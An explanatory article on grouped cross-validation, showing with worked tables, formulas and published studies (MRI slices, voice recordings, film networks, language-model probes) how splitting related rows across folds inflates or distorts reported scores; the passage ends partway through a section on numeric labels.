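# Grouped cross-validation: keeping each mesh, patient or document on one side of the split

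## What cross-validation measures and what it assumes

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will do on new data when the analyst has no new data to test it on. The analyst divides the existing data into parts, trains the model on all parts but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has served once as the test. Grouped cross-validation keeps all the examples from one object on the same side of every split. The examples might be the scans of one patient, the pages of one document, or the elements of one mesh, the net of small polygons that represents a car part in an engineering simulation. Examples from the same object tend to resemble each other in both appearance and label, so a patient's diagnosis is easier to predict when the patient's other scans were in the training data.

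### Rows, units and leakage

A row is one labelled example, such as an image slice, a page, a recording or a single mesh element. It consists of features, which are the measurements given to the model, and a label, which is the correct output. A unit is the natural object that one or more rows come from. If each patient contributes a single blood test, each unit has one row. With repeated measurements, a unit has several. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short segments of brain recording from 30 people, where the sample size for any claim about new people is 30.

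Training data are the rows a model learns from, and test data are the rows the analyst holds back to score it. The analyst holds rows back because a model that merely repeated the labels of its training rows would score perfectly on those rows but predict nothing useful about any others (*Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn).

Holding rows back is a safeguard only if the training data don't reveal those rows' labels in some other way. Leakage is information that the model has in training but won't have when someone uses it. Some leaks are obvious, such as a treatment code that a hospital records after the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict. Others involve no suspicious column. Baygin and colleagues define leakage by the model's intended use and reject a fixed list of forbidden variables. Under that definition, an earlier scan of the same patient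 can be legitimate training data for one purpose and a leak for another.

### Five-fold cross-validation on 20 rows

The table below holds 20 invented rows, five scans from each of four patients. The only feature is the average brightness of the scan, and the label is the patient's diagnosis, ill or well. The model is a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts a scan's label by copying the label of the training scan closest in brightness.

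| Row | Patient | Brightness | Label | Random fold | Grouped fold | Prediction with grouped folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | ill | 3 | 1 | ill |
| 2 | A | 11 | ill | 1 | 1 | ill |
| 3 | A | 12 | ill | 4 | 1 | ill |
| 4 | A | 13 | ill | 1 | 1 | ill |
| 5 | A | 14 | ill | 5 | 1 | ill |
| 6 | B | 29 | ill | 2 | 2 | well |
| 7 | B | 30 | ill | 5 | 2 | well |
| 8 | B | 31 | ill | 3 | 2 | well |
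| 9 | B | 32 | ill | 4 | 2 | well |
| 10 | B | 33 | ill | 2 | 2 | well |
| 11 | C | 42 | well | 4 | 3 | ill |
| 12 | C | 44 | well | 2 | 3 | ill |
| 13 | C | 46 | well | 1 | 3 | well |
| 14 | C | 48 | well | 5 | 3 | well |
| 15 | C | 50 | well | 3 | 3 | well |
| 16 | D | 56 | well | 5 | 4 | well |
| 17 | D | 57 | well | 3 | 4 | well |
| 18 | D | 58 | well | 2 | 4 | well |
| 19 | D | 59 | well | 1 | 4 | well |
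| 20 | D | 60 | well | 4 | 4 | well |

Cross-validation divides the data into parts called folds. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the analyst ignores the patient column and randomly assigns the 20 rows to five folds of four, called random folds.

The analyst then sets fold 1 aside (rows 2, 4, 13 and 19) and trains a model on the other 16 rows. Row 2 has a brightness of 11, and the closest training scans, at 10 and 12, both belong to patient A, who is ill. The model correctly predicts "ill". Row 13, at 46, lies between two other scans of patient C, and the model correctly predicts "well". It labels the fold's other two rows correctly in the same way. The analyst then discards this model, puts fold 1 back, sets fold 2 aside and trains a new model, repeating this through fold 5. At the end, every row has exactly one out-of-fold prediction, meaning a prediction from a model that did not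 train on that row's fold.

The score summarises those predictions. In symbols, for *n* rows,

CV = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*yᵢ*, *ŷᵢ*),

where *yᵢ* is the true label of row *i*, *ŷᵢ* is its out-of-fold prediction, and the loss *L* is the penalty for the difference between them. If *L* is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, CV is the share of wrong predictions. Here it is zero: the model gets 20 out of 20.

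The result describes the training procedure more than any single model, because the analyst has trained five models and will probably train a sixth on all the data for actual use. The sixth model trains on 20 rows, while each of the first five trained on 16, a difference analysts usually ignore.

### When random folds give the right answer

Every way of splitting the rows into folds of four gives a perfect score of 20 out of 20. Each patient has five scans, so at least one is always in the training data. Scans of the same patient differ by at most 8 points of brightness, and scans with different labels differ by at least 9, so the closest training scan always has the correct label. An analyst who repeated the cross-validation a hundred times with different shuffles would get the same score each time and might wrongly conclude that it is reliable.

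Whether the figure is right depends on where the next scans will come from. Textbooks usually justify random folds by assuming that rows are independent and identically distributed, which scikit-learn explains as all samples coming from one process that has no memory of the samples it has already produced. Five scans of one patient plainly fail that test. But the assumption is stronger than it needs to be. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, proved that cross-validation is correct on average under a weaker condition:

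*P*(test row, training rows) = *P*(future row, training rows).

The rows may depend strongly on each other, but test rows must relate to the training rows in the same way that future rows will. Each term in the score is a loss computed from one test row and one set of training rows, so its expected value depends only on their joint distribution. If a future row and its training rows have that same joint distribution, the expected loss is the same. Rabinowicz and Rosset worked with squared error, and Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, showed that the condition suffices for any loss, including the share of rows labelled wrongly by the model.

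Suppose a clinic is following patients A to D and wants to classify the sixth scan of each, using training data that includes the patient's earlier scans. Random folds match that situation closely, because each test row in the table has three or four scans of the same patient among the training rows. For this clinic, 100% is a fair estimate, and grouped folds would give an estimate that is too low.

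A second clinic wants to screen people who walk in for the first time. No scan of patient E will be in the training data, and random folds never test the model under that condition. For this clinic, having the test patient's other labeled scans in the training set is a leak. The model can score perfectly by matching each scan to its patient, even though the training and test sets share no row. Smaller folds do not help. Even if the analyst left out one row at a time, in 20 rounds, four scans of the same patient would remain in training.

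### Grouped folds on the same table

With grouped folds, the condition holds for the second clinic. The analyst assigns whole units to folds, so no unit has rows in both the training and the test data. Four patients allow at most four folds, with one patient in each. When every fold is a single unit, the method is called leave-one-unit-out.

With patient A held out, the closest training scan to any of A's is B's at 29. B is also ill, so the model gets all five of A's scans right. With B held out, the closest training scan to any of B's, which run from 29 to 33, is C's at 42. That scan is labelled "well", so the model gets all of B's scans wrong. With C held out, the model wrongly labels the scans at 42 and 44 "ill" because they are closer to B's, and correctly labels the other three "well" because they are closer to D's. It gets all five of D's scans right. In total, 13 of the 20 predictions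 are correct, or 65%, compared with 50% for labelling every scan "ill".

Low brightness is associated with illness in these data, so the model is of some use to the second clinic, though far less than random folds suggested. The 65% is a very rough estimate because it is based on four patients.

Grouped cross-validation makes the same assumption as ordinary cross-validation, but about patients rather than individual samples. It assumes that future patients will resemble the training patients as much as each held-out patient resembles the others. This is reasonable if all the patients come from the same population. If future patients will come from a different hospital with a different scanner, the folds may need to hold out whole hospitals.

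### Three common forms of dependence

Within-unit dependence means that one row's label gives information about the labels of other rows in the same unit. The patients in the table are the most extreme case, since all five scans of a patient share one label and knowing it for one scan gives it for the other four. Any feature that identifies the patient then predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to the disease. Baygin and colleagues list anatomy, movement habits and the characteristics of the recording device among the features that could identify a patient in brain recordings. The same problem arises with the two eyes of one person.

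Labels vary within a mesh, but neighbouring elements tend to have the same label. In *Evaluating the Quality of Finite Element Meshes with Machine Learning*, Sprave and Drescher (2021) describe how an expert reviewed the meshes of 317 parts of a Mercedes-Benz car body and marked sets of elements for rework. Very often the expert marked a row of otherwise unremarkable elements because it connected bad ones, and sometimes a small patch when the target was a single element. A sound element's label can therefore depend on the elements beside it. The features overlap too, because they include statistics on the surrounding elements, out to four rings. If elements were assigned to folds at random, a test element would typically have some of its immediate neighbours in the training data, with their labels and much of the same input. Sprave and Drescher kept each mesh on one side of the split for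 this reason.

Pages from the same report are dependent because they share a style. A company's annual report may set every heading in the same colour and put every page number in the same corner, so a model trained on ten of its pages has an advantage on the eleventh. Pfitzmann, Auer and colleagues (2022) introduced *DocLayNet*, a collection of 80,863 pages on which people drew boxes around elements such as titles, tables and pictures. They observed that many of the documents had their own styling, and they split the collection only at document boundaries.

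Annotators can add a second source of dependence between pages. In early trials, Pfitzmann and colleagues found that one annotator would draw a single box around a figure with several panels while another would box each panel, and both choices are plausible. If one person labels a whole document, that person's habit affects the labels on all its pages. A model trained on some of those pages can learn the habit and score higher on the rest by repeating it.

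### The scores

Analysts summarise out-of-fold predictions in several ways, and the grouped predictions in the table illustrate most of them. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here 13 of 20. It can be misleadingly high when one label is rare. The expert marked only 2.75% of the elements in Sprave and Drescher's meshes, so a model that passed every element would be about 97% accurate but miss all the marked ones.

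Precision and recall measure performance on the label of interest, called the positive class. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. The model labeled seven scans as ill, and five of those labels were correct, so its precision is 71%. Recall is the share of actual positives that the model found. It found five of the ten scans from ill patients, so its recall is 50%. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.59 here.

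Many models produce a number for each row, such as an estimated probability of illness, and the user chooses the cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well these numbers rank the rows and doesn't require a cut-off. It equals the chance that a random positive row ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

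R-squared measures how well a model predicts numeric labels, such as blood pressure. It is one minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the total squared error of always predicting the mean label. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. According to scikit-learn, the score can also be negative, because a model can do worse than always predicting the mean.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual score for models that draw boxes around objects in an image. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes how to calculate it. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box is large enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Ranking the predicted boxes from most to least confident gives a curve of precision against recall for each class of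 object. The area under that curve is the class's average precision, and mAP is the mean over classes. Pfitzmann and colleagues also average over ten minimum overlaps, from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter-fitting boxes score higher.

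## How dependence within a unit distorts the score

In the four-patient table, the model scored 100% with random folds and 65% with grouped folds. Brightness had some real predictive value there, so the example does not isolate how much of the score comes from having seen the patient before. That part is easier to see when the features are useless for any new unit, because any score above guessing is then distortion.

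### A model with nothing to learn

Suppose the label is a number, such as blood pressure, and is the sum of three parts:

*yᵢⱼ* = *μ* + *uᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*.

Here *yᵢⱼ* is the label of row *j* in unit *i*, and *μ* is the mean over all units. The unit effect *uᵢ*, shared by all rows in unit *i*, is the amount by which their labels tend to lie above or below *μ*. The row noise *eᵢⱼ* differs from row to row. The unit effect and the noise are independent and have mean zero, with variances *T* and *S* respectively. The features identify the unit a row comes from, as a patient number would, and contain no other information.

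A sensible learner predicts a row's label by averaging the labels of the training rows from the same unit. With *k* such rows, the prediction is *μ* + *uᵢ* + *ē*, where *ē* is the average of *k* noise terms. Subtracting this from the true label cancels the mean and the unit effect, and leaves only the test row's own noise minus *ē*. The first has variance *S* and the second *S*/*k*, so under random folds

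expected squared error = *S*(1 + 1/*k*).

A new unit has no rows in the training data. The learner can do no better than predict the overall mean, and it then misses by the whole unit effect plus the noise:

expected squared error = *T* + *S*.

(The true figure is slightly higher, because the learner has to estimate the mean from a limited number of units.)

Let *T* = *S* = 1 and *k* = 8, which is about the number of same-unit rows that five random folds leave in training when each unit has 11 rows. The error is 1.125 under random folds and 2.0 on a new unit. Always predicting the mean also gives an error of 2.0, so random folds give an R-squared of 1 − 1.125/2, or 0.44, but the true value for new units is 0. An analyst whose features are patient numbers would report that they explain 44% of the variation in blood pressure.

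The true R-squared can even be negative. For a new patient, a nearest-neighbour rule predicts the average of some training patient rather than the overall mean, so its error includes the difference between two unrelated unit effects. Its expected squared error is 2*T* + *S*(1 + 1/*k*), or 3.125 here, which gives an R-squared of −0.56. Under random folds it would score the same 0.44 as before.

Most real features also carry some genuine signal. If the learner fits that signal correctly and adds the unit's average deviation from it, the two errors are again *S*(1 + 1/*k*) and *T* + *S*. Their difference, *T* − *S*/*k*, does not depend on how strong the signal is. A score from random folds therefore combines genuine signal with leakage, and the analyst cannot tell from the score alone how much comes from each.

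For the clinic that goes on measuring patients it already knows, 1.125 is still the correct error.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance in the labels that lies between units:

*ρ* = *T*/(*T* + *S*).

It is also the ordinary correlation between the labels of two rows from the same unit, because the unit effect is all that they have in common. In the example it is 0.5. Dividing the random-fold error by *T* + *S* and subtracting from one gives the R-squared that the useless features appear to earn:

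apparent R-squared = *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*)/*k*.

| Intraclass correlation | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

As *k* grows, the apparent R-squared approaches the intraclass correlation, so a model can gain no more than that from knowing the unit alone. Labels that never vary within a unit, like those of the four patients, have an intraclass correlation of 1, so the patients' score could reach 100%.

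Some entries are negative because the learner is crude. When units differ little and *k* is small, a unit's average is mostly noise, and ignoring it would give better predictions. The learner's score is zero at *ρ* = 1/(*k* + 1) and negative below that. A more careful learner moves each unit's average part of the way towards the overall mean, and with the best choice of weight its score is never negative. In the worked example, this raises the score only slightly, from 0.438 to 0.444.

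### Recognition and interpolation

The intraclass correlation describes only the labels. Whether a model can use this correlation to score better depends on the features and the learner. A model can do so in two different ways.

In the derivation above, the model recognizes which unit a row belongs to and recalls that unit's labels. Recognition helps only if the labels share a unit effect, so that *T* is above zero.

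Interpolation can distort the score even without noise or a unit effect, when the label is the same exact function of the features in every unit and the rows of a unit lie close together. For example, suppose the label equals a single feature *x*, each unit has three rows spaced 0.1 apart, and the centres of neighbouring units are 5 apart. If one row is left out, a nearest-neighbour rule uses a training row from the same unit 0.1 away, so its error is 0.1. If the whole unit is left out, the nearest training row is in a neighbouring unit, and the error is between 4.8 and 5. The errors differ because of the distance to the nearest training row, not because the model has identified the unit.

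Mesh elements have overlapping features, so a model can interpolate between them. Where the expert marked a sound element only to connect bad ones, the model can also reproduce that label from the training elements next to it.

The distinction matters when the analyst can collect more data. With twice as many units over the same range of *x*, the interpolating model's error on a left-out unit roughly halves, and with enough units it becomes as small as under random folds. The recognising model's error on a new unit stays at *T* + *S* however many units it is trained on, because the features hold no information about the new unit's effect. In the four-patient table, the cause is uncertain. If illness really does begin below some level of brightness, adding patients would fill the gap between B and C and raise the grouped score. If brightness only happened to separate these four people, adding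 patients would lower the score towards that of guessing.

### When random and grouped folds should agree

Both routes need features that place a row near others from its unit. If the features vary as much within a unit as between units, they don't identify which training rows come from the test row's unit. The learner then averages over rows from all units, and grouped and ungrouped folds give the same score even when the intraclass correlation is high.

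They also need a learner able to use such features. Suppose 100 patients are numbered in arbitrary order and their blood pressures follow the three-part model. A deep decision tree can split the numbers until each patient is separate and average that patient's rows, so it gets the full 0.44. A straight line fitted to the patient number can only capture a trend, and there is none here, so it predicts roughly the mean for everybody and scores about 0 under either kind of folds. Linear models are not safe in general, because one with a column per patient, or with more features than patients, can also give each patient a separate prediction.

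In the interpolation example, the straight line does even better because it recovers the rule exactly and makes no error on old or new units.

A small gap between the scores from random and grouped folds is weak evidence that the rows are independent, because the model may just be unable to exploit the dependence with the features it has. Replacing a linear model with a decision tree, or adding a feature that happens to identify the patient, can open a gap in the same data.

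### When leakage lowers the score

In the cases so far, rows of the same unit tended to share a label, and leakage raised the score. Leakage lowers the score when rows of the same unit tend to have opposite labels, because a near-copy in the training data then pushes the model toward the wrong label.

This happens in datasets built from contrasting pairs. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as its features, to detect whether the text in the prompt contradicted what the model had memorised. The training data came from NQ-Swap, a set of questions with supporting passages in which the right answer has been replaced by another of the same type. Each example supplied one row with the conflict and one without, for 852 rows in all. The two rows in a pair have almost the same text but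 always have different labels.

Yen trained a separate probe on each layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At layer 8, splitting the rows at random gave a held-out accuracy of 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Splitting by example, which kept both rows of a pair on the same side, gave 0.56. The activations at that layer held little usable information about the conflict, so the probe had apparently relied on the similarity between paired rows and predicted the partner's label.

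The formula for the apparent R-squared covers this case if *ρ* can be negative. Pairs with opposite labels have *ρ* = −1 and *k* = 1, which gives an R-squared of −3. Direct calculation gives the same result. If the labels are coded as −1 and 1, a model that always copies the partner's label is off by 2 every time, so its squared error is 4. Always predicting the mean of 0 gives a squared error of 1, so the R-squared is 1 − 4/1 = −3.

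An analyst who sees a score of 0.244 will at least suspect a problem. The distortion is harder to notice in a dataset that mixes contrasting pairs with ordinary repeats, because the two effects can offset each other and leave a score that looks plausible.

Researchers often use held-out accuracy to decide which layer to study, and Yen concluded that accuracy from a leaky split is useless for that purpose. Keeping the pairs together corrected the estimate of accuracy on new NQ-Swap examples, but that accuracy still did not predict which layer would work better on the new task for which Yen wanted the probe. Over 20 splits by example, layer 20 averaged 0.88 accuracy and layer 28 averaged 0.82, yet in the most closely controlled comparison on the new task, layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.63 and layer 28 had one of 0.98.

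### Fewer observations than rows

Dependence within a unit also makes the score less stable, and would do so even if the score were right on average. Eleven measurements of one patient hold less information about patients in general than single measurements of eleven patients, so any statistic computed from them is less stable than it would be with the same number of independent rows.

*Linkage and Autocorrelation Cause Feature Selection Bias in Relational Learning* (Jensen and Neville, 2002) shows how dependence within a unit affects the choice of features. The data covered 1,383 films released in the United States between 1995 and 2000, each labelled by whether it took more than $2 million on its opening weekend. Each film was linked to a studio and to its directors, producers and actors. The researchers gave every studio, director, producer, actor and film a random yes-or-no attribute.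 An algorithm then ranked the five kinds of attribute by how strongly each was associated with the label, using the chi-square statistic, which grows as an association departs from what chance would produce.

The coin flips were all unrelated to the box-office labels, so each kind should have come first in about a fifth of the trials. Instead, the studios' coin flips came first in 74% of the 1,000 trials. When Jensen and Neville replaced the real labels with random ones, that share dropped to 21%.

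They traced the effect to two properties of the data, concentrated linkage and autocorrelation. Linkage is concentrated when many rows share one object. When each row links to exactly one object, as each film does to its studio, they measure this as the number of rows minus the number of units, divided by the number of rows. The measure is 0 if every film has its own studio and approaches 1 as more films share each studio. With 128 studios it was 0.91. Autocorrelation is their term for within-unit dependence, the tendency of linked rows to have similar labels, and they measured it on a scale from 0 to 1.

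| Object | Linkage | Autocorrelation | Trials in which its coin flip came first | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | 0.91 | 0.47 | 74% | 36 |
| Director | 0.23 | 0.65 | 6% | 1,164 |
| Producer | 0.08 | 0.41 | 7% | 851 |
| Actor | 0.01 | 0.17 | 7% | 971 |
| Film | – | – | 5% | 1,383 |

Dependence within a unit seriously distorts the score only when the unit's items resemble each other and there are many of them. Films by the same director resembled each other more than films from the same studio did, but most directors had few films in the sample, and the directors' coin flips had no advantage.

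The effective sample size in the last column is the number of independent rows that would make the chi-square statistic vary as much as it did. Jensen and Neville argued that when all the rows of a unit have the same label, the effective sample size is the number of units. For example, if a studio's films all succeed or all fail, the label and studio attribute of any additional film are already known. With weaker dependence, the effective size lies between the number of units and the number of rows. In simulations with 1,000 rows and as few as 100 units, it fell steadily as linkage and autocorrelation rose, by almost a factor of ten at the extreme.

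They thought their estimate of 36 for the studios was almost certainly too small, because it is below the 128 studios in the sample and because the method fitted the studios' scores badly at the extremes. The comparison with 128 is not decisive, since the number of units sets a floor only when the units are of similar size. If one studio made 90 of 100 films and ten others made one each, the sample would behave much more like one observation than like eleven. Even if the true figure were 128, it would be less than a tenth of the number of films.

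Unstable scores bias feature selection because the algorithm picks the feature with the highest score. Neither a random studio attribute nor a random film attribute is associated with box office on average, but the studio attribute's scores vary much more from one set of coin flips to the next. The highest of several scores therefore tends to be one of the unstable ones. Jensen and Neville's survey *Data Mining in Social Networks* (2002) described the result as algorithms choosing the models with the weakest statistical support.

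Jensen and Neville estimated how unstable each feature's score was by recomputing the scores on many resampled versions of the data. They then tried two ways to discount unstable scores. One ranked features by the low end of each score's plausible range, and the other grouped features whose scores were too close to separate and then ranked them by stability. Neither significantly improved the choice of features. Some studio attributes were useful, so penalizing all of them would have excluded those too.

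Random folds cannot expose such a mistake. Suppose the coin flips happen to put several successful studios on the "yes" side. The attribute then predicts success in both the training films and the test films, because they come from the same studios. If whole studios are held out instead, the test studios have their own coin flips, and the association disappears on average. Jensen and Neville address test scores directly in a companion paper, *Autocorrelation and Linkage Cause Bias in Evaluation of Relational Learners* (2002), and attribute biased evaluation to the same two properties.

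Holding out every studio can also be the wrong test, because a film released next year will probably come from a studio that already has films in the data. *Bias-free hypothesis evaluation in multirelational domains* (2006) argues that earlier corrections dealt with only one special case of the bias that links cause. It proposes a sampling method that builds test sets in which a familiar object is as likely to appear as it is in actual use. This is the condition that Rabinowicz and Rosset later proved sufficient, applied to links.

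### Comparing two models on one network

In some problems, the rows to be predicted are always connected to the training rows. For example, a phone company may know which customers in part of its network are fraudulent and want to classify the rest using calls between customers. Links across the split are legitimate in this case, but dependence still makes it harder to tell whether one model is really better than another.

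A common way to compare two models on a network is to draw a random test set from it, score both models, repeat this perhaps ten times, and apply a t-test to the scores. The t-test compares the average difference between the models with the variation from one test set to the next. With the usual settings, it should find a difference between two equally good models about 5% of the time. Wang, Neville and colleagues (2011) report in *Correcting Bias in Statistical Tests for Network Classifier Evaluation* that this rate can reach 50% on networks.

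They give two reasons. The errors of linked rows go together, so the error rate on a test set varies more than it would with independent rows. For a test set of *n* rows and a model with true error rate *p*, they derive

variance of the error rate = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + *ρ*|*L*|/*n*].

In this formula *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two linked rows, and |*L*| is the number of linked pairs, counting each pair once in each direction. Without links the second bracket is 1 and the formula is the textbook one. (If the rows form equal units of *g* rows, all linked to each other, the bracket becomes 1 + (*g* − 1)*ρ*, which statisticians call the design effect.)

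The other reason is that the test sets overlap. When each contains 210 of the same 300 rows, most rows appear in most test sets, and a model that gets a row wrong once will usually get it wrong again. The ten scores therefore resemble each other more than scores from ten separate networks would. With the settings Wang and colleagues used in their simulations, and ignoring the links, their formula gives a visible variance of about 45% of that expected from independent test sets. Because the real uncertainty is larger than the textbook value and the visible uncertainty is smaller, chance differences come out as significant in the t-test.

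The same four researchers had earlier proposed network cross-validation to remove the overlap. It divides the network into test sets that share no rows, as in ordinary cross-validation. For each test set, the analyst draws training rows from the rest of the network, and may use only some of them to match the share of rows whose labels will be known in practice. The leftover rows belong to neither set. The model still predicts their labels, because its predictions for neighbouring rows depend on one another, but only the test rows count towards the score.

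Network cross-validation made false alarms rare, but it also missed real differences. In a 300-row network with ten folds, each test set has only 30 rows. When two simulated classifiers differed by 4 percentage points in error rate, network cross-validation detected the difference about 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore returned to the large overlapping test sets and used a formula to add the missing variance. Their corrected test detected the same difference about 80% of the time and raised even fewer false alarms.

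A repeat of the comparison used two real classifiers on 1,543 films from 2003 to 2007, divided into six networks in which films that shared a producer were linked. Measuring false alarms requires two equally good models, so some of the better classifier's predictions were made wrong until the two matched. The corrected test again had a false-alarm rate close to that of network cross-validation and detected far more of the real differences. The correction depends on simplifying assumptions, above all that every linked pair has the same error correlation and that unlinked rows are independent. It would therefore treat two films from the same studio as independent if they had different producers.

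## How much the reported score changes

A researcher can measure this kind of leakage by scoring one model twice on the same data, once with random folds and once with grouped folds. The random-fold score minus the grouped-fold score estimates how much random folds overstate performance on new units, as long as nothing else differs between the two runs. In several published comparisons, something else did differ, such as the number of rows per person or the list of possible labels, so the gap also includes the effect of that change.

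Published gaps run from zero to 55 percentage points of accuracy.

### Brain scans and blood cells

The widest gaps come from an earlier study of brain scans. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. An MRI scan is three-dimensional, but many researchers cut it into flat slices and classify each slice as a separate picture. Each slice is then a row, and each person is a unit. The slices of one brain resemble each other and carry the same diagnosis.

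Yagis and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation with three image-recognition networks. Half the people in each dataset were patients, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows the lowest and highest share of slices that the three networks labelled correctly.

| Data | People | Random folds | Grouped folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (OASIS) | 200 | 94–99% | 66–69% |
| Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 200 | 95–97% | 66–70% |
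| Parkinson's (PPMI) | 200 | 94–96% | 47–48% |
| Alzheimer's (small samples of OASIS) | 34 | 99% | 54–57% |
| Parkinson's (Versilia) | 34 | 93–98% | 43–54% |
| OASIS with random diagnoses | 200 | 94–96% | 49–53% |

For a single network, the gap ranged from 25 to 55 points.

The last row comes from a control experiment in which the researchers gave each of the 200 people in OASIS a random diagnosis, the same for all of that person's slices. Nothing in the images could then predict a new person's diagnosis, and with grouped folds the networks scored about 50%. With random folds they scored about 95%, which they could only do by recognising whose brain a slice came from. With the real diagnoses and random folds, they scored 94% to 99%. A random-fold score in the mid-nineties is therefore almost no evidence that the scans contain any sign of disease.

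Random folds gave 93% or more on every dataset, so the size of the gap depended mostly on the grouped score. The gap was widest on the Parkinson's data and the small Alzheimer's samples, where the networks scored poorly on new people. On OASIS, random folds made the networks look better with less data. Cutting the sample from 200 people to 34 raised the random-fold score from 97% to 99%, but lowered the average grouped score from 67% to 55%.

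The networks fitted their training slices almost perfectly in most runs, even when they did poorly on new people. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this overfitting might have raised the grouped scores and narrowed the gap. It could not have raised the grouped scores for the random diagnoses, where no network can beat 50% on average.

Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, found a much smaller gap on images of blood cells. The dataset had 10,661 pictures of single cells from 73 people, some of them with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. An existing image network turned each picture into 1,280 numbers, and two standard classifiers learned to pick out the malignant cells from those numbers. The classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.916 with random folds, and 0.880 and 0.878 with grouped folds, a drop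 of about 0.039 for each. This is one of the best-controlled measurements available, because the features, the classifiers and the number of folds stayed the same.

The gap may be small because the image network was frozen. It had been trained on everyday photographs and was not adjusted to these cells, so it could not learn to recognize the staining of each patient's sample. Albzour expects larger gaps from networks trained on the cells themselves, but did not test this. The score also had less room to rise. Random folds gained a third of the 0.12 between the grouped AUROC of 0.88 and a perfect score. On the 200 OASIS scans, they gained about nine-tenths of the difference between the grouped accuracy and 100%.

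Even the grouped scores were optimistic. The two classifiers scored only 0.744 and 0.781 on another 1,867 images, from 28 people outside the original 73. These scores are 0.10 to 0.14 below the grouped ones, a larger drop than the leakage gap. The new images came from a separate phase of the competition that supplied the data, and its patients or slides may have differed from the first set. The scores are also uncertain because they come from only 28 people. For the best network in the study, resampling those people gave a 95% interval for AUROC from 0.77 to 0.93.

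### One set of voice recordings, three pairs of scores

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) measured how much the split changed the score on a widely used public dataset of voice recordings for Parkinson's disease, which affects the voice. The dataset holds 195 recordings of 32 people, 24 with the disease and 8 without, with six or seven recordings per person. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate the probability of disease. It used 22 acoustic measurements and an elastic-net penalty, which shrinks the weights and drops the least useful features.

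Their main comparison gave an AUROC of 0.892 when they split the recordings at random and 0.780 when they kept each person's recordings together. The two runs also differed in other ways. The random run used 20 splits, each with 70% of the recordings for training, and gave all recordings equal weight. The grouped run used five folds and class weighting, which makes mistakes on the rarer healthy class count for more during training.

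They therefore ran a controlled comparison, or ablation, in which only the grouping differed. Both versions used class weighting and five folds, with ten reshuffles. They scored each version in two ways, by averaging the AUROC over folds and by pooling all the out-of-fold predictions.

| Comparison | Random | Grouped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, averaged over splits or folds | 0.892 | 0.780 | 0.112 |
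| Controlled, averaged over folds | 0.899 | 0.723 | 0.175 |
| Controlled, pooled | 0.892 | 0.693 | 0.200 |

The scores from random splits barely change, so class weighting and the number of splits made little difference to them. Almost all the disagreement about the size of the gap between random and grouped scores comes from the grouped scores.

The difference between 0.780 and 0.723 comes mainly from how people were divided among folds. Both figures are averages over grouped folds with class weighting, but 0.780 comes from a single division of the 32 people and 0.723 from ten. With only eight healthy people, the score depends heavily on who is in which fold. The pooled AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.063 across the ten divisions. For the single division, changing how the software ordered people with equal numbers of recordings moved the result between 0.76 and 0.81.

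The drop from 0.723 to 0.693 comes from the scoring method. An average over folds ranks each recording only against others in its own fold, which often contains just one or two healthy people. The pooled score ranks every recording against every other, including those scored by a different fold's model, whose outputs may be higher or lower overall. Datta and Miranda Soberanis report both and treat the pooled figure as more stable.

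The controlled pooled gap of 0.200 is the best estimate of the effect of grouping, but it is imprecise. Resampling by person, keeping each person's recordings together, gave a 95% interval of 0.087 to 0.330. The grouped scores are well above 0.5, so the recordings carry some information about the disease in people who were not in the training data.

The same leak looked minor when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell only from 0.960 to 0.929 in the main comparison. Scores on this metric start high because three-quarters of the people had Parkinson's, so a model that labeled every recording as Parkinson's would already have a precision of about 75%.

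Datta and Miranda Soberanis also tried a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it scored 0.829 on the grouped folds. They conclude that a more flexible model does not recover the lost performance. But they compare this score with the logistic regression's 0.892 and give no random-fold score for the forest, so we don't know how much the forest's score drops from random to grouped folds. The drop could well be larger than the logistic regression's, since a forest can isolate individual people.

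### Symptom severity and blood pressure

When the label is a number, leakage can make a useless model look modestly predictive. The second dataset in the Parkinson's audit contains 5,875 voice recordings that 42 patients made at home, about 140 each. The label is the patient's total score on a standard symptom-severity scale, and the features are 16 acoustic measurements plus age and sex. An elastic-net linear model had an R-squared of 0.105 with random folds and −0.037 with grouped folds.

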